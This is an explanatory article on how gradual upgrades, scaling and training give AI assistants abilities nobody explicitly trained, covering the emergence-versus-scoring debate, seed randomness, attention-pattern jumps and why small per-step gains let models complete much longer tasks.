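# How gradual upgrades can give AI assistants abilities they were never explicitly trained for

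## What counts as an upgrade, and what counts as a task nobody trained for

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks described in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers change them constantly, sometimes replacing the core of the program and sometimes adding little more than a link to an email account. Occasionally an assistant turns out to do something that nobody set out to teach it. The ability may have appeared suddenly, or it may have grown through many small improvements that people noticed late and remembered as a leap. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what an upgrade changes and which of at least four different things people mean when they say that nobody trained the assistant for a task.

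### How developers make an assistant

The core of an AI assistant is a model, which is a mathematical function that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input text into a likely continuation. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Developers build it in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes these stages in order.

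The first stage is pre-training, in which the developer has the model predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, most of them text. After a wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, continues a text fluently but isn't much help to someone who wants a question answered.

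Post-training makes the model more useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good one. People can rate the answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check them, since a sum has a correct result and a program either passes its tests or fails. When a computer checks the answers this way, nobody has to show the model how to reach the result.

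People use AI models as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects GPT-5 and other models to a chat window, web access and other applications. Developers call much of the software around the models "scaffolding". It reads a model's output, and if the output contains a request, such as a web search, it carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new input. Scaffolding can also store notes between sessions, which serve as memory. Permissions determine which accounts and programs the system may access, and whether a person must approve an action first.

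### Kinds of upgrade

An upgrade is any change that lets an assistant already in use do more. There are five kinds. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), which lists dated changes to the versions of ChatGPT for companies and universities. The payment example comes from OpenAI's *Notes de la versió* (2026), the Catalan edition of its general release notes.

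| Upgrade | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The model itself | GPT-6.1 Sol arrives in ChatGPT's work and coding modes, September 2026 |
| Further training | The model's weights | A developer trains an existing model to use a web browser |
| More computation per answer | How long the model works on a question | A user moves GPT-6 from "Instant" towards "Extra High" |
| Added tools | What the model connects to | A plugin lets ChatGPT read and send messages on a Mac, August 2026 |
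| Wider permissions | What the system may do with its connections | ChatGPT Wallet lets an agent pay once the user approves, November 2026 |

Some upgrades replace the model or train it further. Others add tools or permissions, which can still make a large difference even though they leave the model unchanged. For example, the announcement of ChatGPT Wallet mentions no new model, but an agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal) that used to find a sweater and leave the payment to its user can now pay as well. Giving a model more computation for each answer also leaves its weights unchanged, but developers first had to train it to use the extra time well by having it write out intermediate steps before it answers.

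Upgrades that take little computation can still have large effects. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed improvements that developers make after the main training run: tools, better prompts, scaffolding, picking the best of several answers, and generating new training data. For most of these methods, achieving the same gain through training alone would have taken more than five times as much computation, and for some more than twenty times. Where a method required further training, that usually took under 1% of the computation used in the original run. These estimates come from published results rather than new experiments, and they are three years old. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use,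 and less from model size.

### Four meanings of "never explicitly trained"

Translation shows how much the wording of "a task nobody trained for" matters. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of the models in ChatGPT. It could translate a little between English and French, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described this ability as one gained without task-specific training.

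Saying that the model was never trained to translate can mean that translation was not its training objective, which was to predict the next word of web pages. That is true, but it is also true of nearly everything a text predictor can do, including writing grammatical English, so we learn little from it.

A much stronger meaning is that the training data contained no translation, and in this sense the claim is false for GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, reports that Radford, Wu and colleagues had deliberately removed non-English pages and were surprised by the model's translation results. They then searched the remaining 40 gigabytes and found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in 4,000. Some of it was in English articles that quoted a French phrase and explained it. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations,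 GPT-2 scored 11.5 translating French into English and 5 translating English into French. The best system of the time that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5 into English.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined the training text of Google's PaLM, a far larger model from 2022, and found over 30 million pairs of sentences that were translations of each other, across 44 languages. Nobody had put them there on purpose. To see whether they mattered, the researchers trained small versions of the model with and without the passages that contained such pairs. At one billion weights, removing the passages lowered the score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1. At eight billion, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. An eight-billion-weight model trained on almost nothing but English still scored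 17.3, though some foreign text will have slipped through the imperfect filters.

So larger models seem to need fewer traces of a task in their training data, but this doesn't show that they can do without any. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, point out that proving an ability didn't come from the training data would require showing that nothing in that data could have been its basis. They knew of no method for doing this, even for models whose data is public, and concluded that there was no evidence for untrained abilities in this sense.

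People may also mean that there was no targeted training, in which someone chooses examples or rewards to teach the task. Translation by GPT-2 and PaLM fits this definition, because their makers collected text in bulk and it happened to include translations.

Finally, translation may be untrained in the sense that the product's makers did not build it as a function. ChatGPT could translate for years before it had a translation feature. OpenAI launched one on a separate web page on 15 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026). The page has two text boxes, like Google Translate, and El.kz's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Translate* (2026) noted that users of the chatbot could already get translations by asking. However, OpenAI had listed translation in the 2019 announcement as an application it expected.

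The word "emergent" adds to the confusion. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that researchers use it both for sudden jumps in test scores and for anything a model was not explicitly trained to do. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even broader use, covering every ability a model picks up while learning to predict text.

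When judging upgrades, it is most useful to call an ability untrained if developers chose no examples or rewards for the task, even if the task occurs somewhere in the training text. Almost every ability would count as untrained if the task only had to differ from the training objective, and nobody could prove that an ability was untrained if the task had to be absent from the training data.

### Latent and newly acquired abilities

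When an assistant does something new, the model may have been capable of it all along. Researchers usually asked PaLM to translate by writing the target language's name in English, such as "French:", and letting the model continue. Briakou and colleagues looked at how translations appeared in the training text and tried the language's own name instead, such as "Français:". The average score for translating out of English rose from 31 to 45 on chrF, a measure of overlap in short runs of letters. Much of the problem had been that the model answered in the wrong language. It used the right one 69% of the time with the usual prompt and 97% with the new one. The model's weights were the same with both prompts, so the ability was latent, meaning the model already had it but nobody had found a prompt that brought it out.

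Further training can bring out a latent ability or add one that was missing, and it is hard to tell which has happened. One test is to have the model try a problem many times before and after the training. If the earlier model gets it right at least once in 128 attempts, the training has arguably made it more reliable at something it could already do. Studies that used this test on standard mathematics and programming found that reinforcement learning added no new abilities, whereas studies on unusual synthetic tasks found large gains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses a controlled experiment to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning produced new ability when pre-training had covered the task only thinly and the practice problems were just within the model's reach. Problems that were much easier or much harder did not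 help.

The distinction matters for explaining where an ability came from, but less to a user. A model that is right once in 128 attempts is no use to someone who cannot tell which attempt was right. If training makes it right nine times in ten, that training has, for practical purposes, created the ability.

### The claim in five steps

The argument that gradual upgrades produce untrained abilities runs as follows.

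1. Upgrades are small and frequent. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI logged changes to the enterprise and university versions of ChatGPT on ten separate days. Many were administrative, but others let the assistant work through plugins during a voice call, or run shared tasks on a schedule.

2. Upgrades raise general skills that serve many tasks. In *RLVE* (2025), researchers trained four models on growing collections of checkable exercises and tested them on 50 kinds of exercise kept out of the training. The more kinds a model had practised, the better it did on the unfamiliar ones; more practice on the same kinds was not enough. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar spillover from practice inside a simulated computer. A small model that had wandered about in it learned to work in fewer, more purposeful steps, and the habit carried over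 to other subjects.

3. A task that needs several skills or steps can therefore become possible after a small gain. An assistant that can search, read and write but cannot recover from its own mistakes will fail at most long jobs. Mend that one weakness and many jobs come within reach together, including some that no developer had in mind.

4. Nobody can test every task, so some abilities come to light after release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that a test can show that an ability is present but hardly ever that it is absent, because a better prompt may bring it out later.

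5. People notice when a task becomes worth delegating, and later recall a jump. An assistant that succeeds four times in ten may cost more in checking than it saves. Somewhere above that lies a usefulness threshold, the success rate at which handing over the task becomes cheaper than doing it oneself. A user who crosses it changes habits in a week, however slowly the success rate rose.

This explanation depends mostly on general skills, because if training on one task improved only that task, upgrades would produce only planned abilities. The evidence that training spills over to other tasks is good, but it comes from research experiments, not from records of how a commercial assistant changed month by month. The claim that people notice new abilities late is separate, and it could be true even of abilities that were deliberately trained. Someone who gave up on an assistant in spring may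 be just as surprised in autumn if its makers spent the summer training it on exactly the task it had failed.

### Two rival views

Some researchers hold that certain jumps are real, meaning that an ability can be missing from every smaller model and present in a larger one (the definition of "emergent" that became standard in 2022), and that observing the smaller models could not have predicted it. Critics reply that the jump often comes from how the ability is scored. When they are right about a case, it fits the gradual account of small steps noticed late, which otherwise doesn't explain it.

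The other rival explanation accepts that progress is gradual but denies that the abilities are untrained. Rogers and Luccioni say that when developers find an area where a model does badly, they usually collect, label or manufacture data for it. Krakauer and colleagues complain of "endless benchmark targeting" and think that most of what people call emergence in language models is ordinary learning from very rich material. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks strengthens their case, since developers have applied it directly to mathematics and programming, where assistants have improved so much.

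This second objection is harder to settle than the first because it depends on facts that companies seldom publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training data among the things developers disclose little about. GPT-2's translations can be traced to stray French sentences in its training data because its makers looked for them and reported what they found. Outsiders cannot tell how much of ChatGPT's translation ability today comes from text collected in bulk and how much comes from examples OpenAI picked for the purpose.

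## Text predictors that learned to translate and add: a real jump or an effect of scoring?

In 2019, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-2 on summarizing and answering factual questions as well as translation, without training it on examples of any of these tasks. It did well on CoQA, a test in which a system reads a passage and then answers a series of questions about it. GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, a 100-point measure of how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. That equalled or beat three of the four older systems used for comparison, without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples. Larger versions of the model did better than smaller ones, so the obvious next step was to build a much larger one.

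### GPT-3 learns to add

OpenAI did so in 2020 with GPT-3, which had the same training objective and came in eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Its paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, is named after a way of testing the model in which the researchers put a few solved examples into the prompt before the real question. The examples don't change the weights, so this isn't training in the ordinary sense, but they do show what kind of answer to produce.

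With 64 examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 39.2 BLEU when translating French into English, where GPT-2 had scored 11.5. Unlike GPT-2's training data, GPT-3's was not filtered to remove foreign text, which made up about 7% of the words, and this helps explain the improvement. Translation also improved smoothly with model size for every language pair tested.

The results for arithmetic were different. The researchers generated ten sets of 2,000 random problems and put fifty solved examples in each prompt. They used an all-or-nothing score, which counts an answer only if every digit is right.

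| Weights | Two-digit sums right | Three-digit sums right |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2% | under 1% |
| Next three sizes | 4 to 5% | under 1% |
| 2.7 billion | 9% | under 1% |
| 6.7 billion | 12% | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 56% | 8% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80% |

The six models with up to 6.7 billion weights could not do three-digit addition, and their results gave no sign that a seventh or eighth, larger model would be able to. The largest model also got about a quarter of four-digit sums and about a tenth of five-digit sums right.

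The table makes the change look a little more clear-cut than it was. It includes no model between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, so we cannot tell how the scores rose in between. The scores also depended on the prompt. With one solved example instead of fifty, the 13-billion-weight model got 73% of two-digit sums right, and with no example it got 15%. The gap between model sizes was partly a difference in how much help a model needed to produce the right kind of answer.

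Addition counts as untrained under the definition used here, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen examples or rewards to teach it. To check whether the model had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training text for their three-digit problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Wrong answers often looked like a failure to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall. The search could have missed sums written in other ways, such as a table of figures in an account book, and a large sample of the web will contain plenty of worked arithmetic. The model very probably learned to add from examples that people had written down for other reasons.

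The researchers also invented word puzzles that the web was unlikely to contain. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, and the model had to recover the word. The 13-billion-weight model succeeded 27% of the time and the largest model 67%. In another, the model had to spell a reversed word the right way round, and even the largest model succeeded less than once in 200 tries. Larger models gained some unplanned abilities but not others, and it was not obvious from the puzzles which ones they would gain.

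### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

Two years later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and this definition became standard. On a graph of score against model size, the line for such an ability stays near chance and then rises sharply. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the line from the smaller models.

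One of their graphs showed models' scores on arithmetic problems that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. They measured a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations, which corresponds to the 13-billion-weight version. Google's LaMDA stayed near zero until about 10²³ operations, which corresponds to 68 billion weights.

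Another graph showed results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from history to law. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better. This is perhaps stranger than the arithmetic result, because one might expect a model to learn so many unrelated subjects one at a time.

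Experts have misread such flat lines. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the answers right. GPT-3 scored 49.4% even at its largest size. The OpenAI researchers tried phrasing the task in several ways, without success, and suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. More scale turned out to be enough. Google later trained PaLM, which had broadly the same design but 540 billion weights, and it did better than chance.

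Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, did not. They suggested that better training data and differences in design might be the reason. Upgrades other than added size can therefore produce an ability that seemed out of reach for models of a given size.

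### The objection: the score makes the jump

There were early signs that models were improving even while their scores stayed flat. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones favoured "George Washington" for both questions, ignoring the word "second". Only still larger models got both right. A score that counts only correct answers would give the middle group no credit for naming a president on the second question. But the paper reports that the probability of the correct answer rose smoothly with model size, in arithmetic as well.

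*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned this into a general argument with four steps.

1. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or in this case digits. Developers measure how well it predicts them by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct token. A lower loss is better.

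2. As models grow, the loss falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues used the formula loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The argument doesn't depend on this particular curve, only on its being smooth.

3. The probability of getting one token right is p = e^(−loss), which therefore rises smoothly too.

4. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the score counts it only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.

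For an answer of five tokens, the numbers come out like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Tokens right out of five, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the share of answers that are entirely right rises by 14 percentage points at the first step and 42 at the second. The effect is stronger for longer answers, since a model that gets 90% of tokens right gets a twenty-token answer entirely right only 12% of the time.

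The jump can also look sharper than it is when a test has too few questions or when researchers have tested too few large models. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.2 will get a five-token answer right about once in 3,125 attempts. On a test of 2,000 questions it will most likely score zero, and so seem to lack an ability that it has to a small degree. And if researchers have tested no models between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, any steep climb in that range will look like a sudden jump.

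Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption in the fourth step is false. A model that fails to carry a 1 may get more than one digit wrong as a result. They used p^L as an approximation and found that it gave curves of about the same shape as the published ones.

### What happened when researchers changed the score

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having the four GPT-3 models then open to outsiders multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each one. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

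They also kept the all-or-nothing score and tested the models on many more problems. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. The low scores fell as answers got longer, at roughly the rate p^L predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results for other companies' models. BIG-Bench, a public collection of over 200 tests, uses 39 scoring methods, and at most five of these produced a possible jump. Two methods accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei had compiled by hand. These were exact match, the all-or-nothing score for written answers, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit when the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. The jumps that LaMDA had shown under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which depends on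 how much probability a model gives to the correct option.

Finally, the researchers produced jumps in image-recognition networks, which were not known for emergent abilities. The accuracy of small networks at reading handwritten digits rises smoothly with size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified a whole set of images correctly, the curve showed a jump like the well-known ones from language models.

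This is strong evidence about arithmetic, which had been the best-known example, but it has gaps. The smooth curves for GPT-3 rest on the four models available to test, none of which had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. Several of the models in the original claims were private, so outsiders could not rescore their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they had shown only that some of the reported emergent abilities were probably mirages, and that language models might still have real ones.

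Schaeffer was bolder in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). If artificial general intelligence emerges, he said, "we should be able to see it coming". That doesn't quite follow. Someone who already has the large model can find a score on which its ability grew smoothly, but predicting the ability would require choosing the right score beforehand and knowing what value makes the task possible. Wei and colleagues had run a similar check in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose test scores were flat, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise.

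### Who needs the whole answer?

Stanford HAI's article describes exact match as harsh because it treats a sum that is wrong by one digit as no better than one that is wrong by a billion. For many purposes that harshness is appropriate. A treasurer adding up the year's accounts can't use a total with four of its five digits right, and the same is true of a telephone number, a password or a line of computer code. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want from the answer.

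So the objection doesn't make the jump unreal for a user. It places the jump in usefulness and not in the model. Between p = 0.7 and p = 0.9 nothing dramatic happens to the model in the example above, but it goes from failing five times in six to succeeding more often than not. Someone who tries it before and after will reasonably report that it has learned to add. (The same multiplication applies to a job with many steps, each of which has to go right.)

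This explains how gradual improvement can produce untrained abilities. General training makes a model slightly more likely to get each token right. Short answers therefore become reliable early and longer ones later, and accuracy at each length rises fairly quickly, even though nobody trained the model specifically for those answers.

### Abilities that stay abrupt on smoother scores

If scoring explained everything, every jump would vanish under a smooth enough score. Some haven't.

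MMLU is a useful test here because each answer is a single letter, so p^L is just p. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that many of their examples were tasks of this kind. The critics replied that multiple-choice grading is itself abrupt, since a model gets no credit even when it ranks the correct option a close second, and full credit once that option ranks first.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests that reply. The researchers took snapshots of language models during training and gave them MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. They scored the snapshots by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option, and by the Brier score. On all three, the models did no better than guessing until their loss on the training text fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. This conflicts with what Schaeffer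 and colleagues found for LaMDA. The two groups used different models and questions, so both may be right about their own cases, but the 2024 result shows that a smooth score doesn't always give a smooth curve.

A smaller experiment gives similar evidence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a small model in which several continuous measures, including statistics of the words it produced, shifted at the same point in training. A change of score can't easily explain that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, summarizes the dispute as of November 2026: the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others, and researchers have seen sharp changes on continuous scores, on single examples, and inside models as they train.

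### Identical models, different luck

Most graphs of ability against size are based on one model at each size, because training a large model is expensive and researchers usually don't repeat it. But training is partly random, since the weights start at random values and the examples come in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both. If two models that differ only in their seeds can end up with different abilities, a single line on a graph may be misleading. Neither side paid much attention to this problem at first.

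In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used models small enough to train in a few hours, and trained 200 at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size fell into two groups, with few in between. One group had learned a way of adding that also worked on longer numbers, and the other had not.

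If a researcher trains only one model per size, the graph shows a sudden leap when a model from the failing group happens to precede one from the successful group, and a gentle slope when successive models come from the same group. Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in their own data by picking different seeds. Across all 200 models, the share that succeeded and the average score both rose gradually with size.

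They then checked whether the scoring had produced the two groups. They scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous version of requiring every token to be right. The two groups remained, so these models really did either have the ability or lack it.

There was also a real threshold. Models with only one layer never learned the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three layers. Most models didn't succeed until they were larger than that, so a researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

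Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with real language models, though they had to economise. They took Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued the training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With the half-billion-weight model, the results depended on how much of the mixture was MMLU:

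- At 5%, most of the 80 models scored near zero.
- At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above.
- Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better.

The model with 1.5 billion weights reached that level every time with the 10% mixture. The loss also split into two groups at 10%, but the loss on ordinary text varied smoothly from model to model.

This experiment is limited evidence about untrained abilities because the researchers deliberately trained on MMLU questions. Guessing scores 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model answered with a valid letter at all. That may explain something about the original MMLU graphs, since a model can know a good deal of history and still score zero if it hasn't learned the format. The experiment doesn't show that models acquire knowledge of history by luck.

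Their experiment on grammar is closer to the question. Small models learned to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?". The examples fitted two rules, the one English follows and a cruder one based on word order, so the researchers tested the models on sentences where the rules disagree. Models with three layers scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Of the 80 models with six layers, most scored 100%, following the English rule, and some scored zero, following the word-order rule. The extra capacity had made the models more consistent, but which rule they learned still depended on chance.

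### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked inside language models for the cause of such jumps. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies of the weights throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each.

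One of their tasks was simple repetition. The prompt contains a sequence of numbers and then most of the same sequence again, and the model has to supply the next number. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Among those that learned, the timing varied widely from seed to seed, though larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct number stayed very low for most of the training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, a gap of 1,000 training steps out of 143,000.

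To explain this, the researchers looked at attention, the part of a language model that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction. A model has many attention heads, and each distributes its weight over the earlier tokens in its own pattern. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, some heads concentrated on the token just before the current one and others on the token to copy, both of which the task requires.

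A coincidence in timing wouldn't prove that the attention patterns caused the ability, so Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the model from just before the jump, which could not do the task, and forced a few of its attention heads to use the patterns from just after. They left the rest of the model unchanged. With 16 heads altered, the earlier model gained most of the later one's performance. The same approach worked on three other tasks, including identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

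They also built artificial tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern in advance. In one, each output digit depended on three of sixteen input digits, and the model had to discover which three. The model improved in sudden steps, one each time it found the right inputs for an output digit. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right inputs from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. It seems that getting half the pattern right helps very little, so the model can't work towards it gradually and makes no visible progress until it happens to find most of it.

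This is the best evidence so far that some jumps are real events inside a model. The study's main limitation is its small scale. Its largest model had 410 million weights, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020, and its tasks were single prompts, such as completing a repeated sequence. Addition or translation presumably depends on many such patterns, learned at different times. If so, the separate jumps would combine into a more gradual improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis, in which a language model learns many small, separate skills and can do a task once it has all the skills the task requires.

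Both sides would then be partly right. Small components can arrive abruptly, broad abilities can improve smoothly because they average over many components, and an all-or-nothing score can make that smooth improvement look abrupt. Luck would also affect which narrow abilities a model gains. A developer that can afford only one training run at its largest size might find an ability in the new model that a second run would have lacked.

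### Can anyone forecast a particular ability?

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers can calculate in advance how far a given amount of data and computation will lower a model's loss on general text. This makes a large training run a fairly safe investment, but it is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, scored under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion weights and 60% at 280 billion.

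Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather. A forecaster can confidently predict that July will be warmer than March without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day. Any one skill accounts for a tiny part of the text a model predicts, so it can change quickly while the model's average performance hardly changes.

They add that a model can also have latent abilities. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 that its makers had trained further for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right input they could get it to discuss any topic. The rest of GPT-3's abilities had been available in the game the whole time, and a forecast based on size would not have included them.

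Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast individual abilities directly. They took small models that did no better than chance on a task, trained them a little on that task, and found that the ability appeared at a smaller size than it otherwise would. They then varied the number of training examples, measured how far this threshold moved, and fit a curve to predict when models without the extra training would start to succeed.

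They tried this on four standard tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, where larger models had already shown the jump, so the predictions could be checked. In some cases the method correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That is useful, but the range is short compared with the step from the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 to the full model, which took about thirteen times as much computation by Wei and colleagues' figures. The method also works only for a task that someone has already thought of, because it requires training examples for it. OpenAI could have used it to predict three-digit addition, for example, but only if someone had thought to look for that ability.

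Work from 2025 and 2026 has done more to explain jumps than to predict them. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues forecast an ability in a model that did not yet exist. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a forecaster needs to know, for each model size, how likely a training run is to produce the ability and how well the model performs if it has the ability. Estimating that likelihood takes many training runs, which nobody can afford at the scale of a commercial model. Baherwani and colleagues identified the attention patterns that mattered by comparing a model before and after the jump, so they had to know that the jump had happened.

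Stanford HAI reported in May 2026 that researchers had used statistical methods from educational testing to greatly reduce the computation needed to predict how the overall performance of the largest models will scale. This could save developers millions of dollars. But a developer who wants to know whether its next model will have a particular new ability still mostly has to train the model and test it.

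## How a small gain per step lets a model finish much longer tasks

A model that adds two five-digit numbers has to get only a few tokens right, but one that books a trip or repairs a program may have to get hundreds of steps right. The chances of getting each step right multiply, just as they do for tokens under an all-or-nothing score. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) worked out what this means for long tasks and then measured how far real models get. They wanted to know whether larger models are still worth paying for when each new one adds so little to scores on short tests.

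### The formula

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p. Assume that p is the same at every step, that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, and that the model never repairs a mistake. As with the tokens of an answer, it then gets all of H steps right with probability p^H. To find the length of task that it completes with some chosen probability s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

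p^H = s, so H × ln(p) = ln(s), so **H = ln(s) / ln(p)**

| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 11 | 13% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is very nearly minus the error rate, so the task length the model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles that length, because the model gets on average twice as far before its first mistake, which under these assumptions ends the task.

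A test of single steps would barely show the change. On 200 one-step questions, a model with 99% accuracy gets about two wrong, a model with 99.5% gets about one wrong, and a model with 99.9% usually gets none wrong. Someone reading those scores might conclude that progress had stopped, although the last model can complete tasks ten times as long as the first. Each doubling of task length also takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before. For a model to have a 50% chance of finishing the task, going from 8 steps to 16 requires step accuracy to rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, but going from 64 to 128 requires a rise only from 98.9% to 99.5%.

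### An experiment on execution alone

An agent that fails at a long task may have made a bad plan, lacked knowledge, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the slips. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model had no decisions to make, because it was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needed (the dictionary).

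They ran this on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion weights, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. But the best of the seven, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. By the formula, that corresponds to a step accuracy of at most 95.5%, well below its near-perfect accuracy on the first step. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, though three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a precise law.

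The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models that only had to look up words, or only had to add two numbers, stayed almost perfect over long runs. Their accuracy fell when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

Another experiment measured how much a model could do in one answer by finding the longest list of words, supplied all at once, that it could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, among the largest open models of the time, could not handle more than six words. Models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering did far better. The last column below shows what the formula implies for s = 0.8.

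| Model (2025) | Steps in one answer | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A test of a few hundred single steps would barely show a difference between these models. The figures are rough because the researchers could afford only 20 to 50 runs of each commercial model, and a model may have corrected some mistakes in its reasoning before it answered. Because a model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel instead of one at a time, the researchers repeated the test with chains of small matrices to multiply, which are harder to shortcut. Models again needed to think first, and could not multiply even two matrices without doing so.

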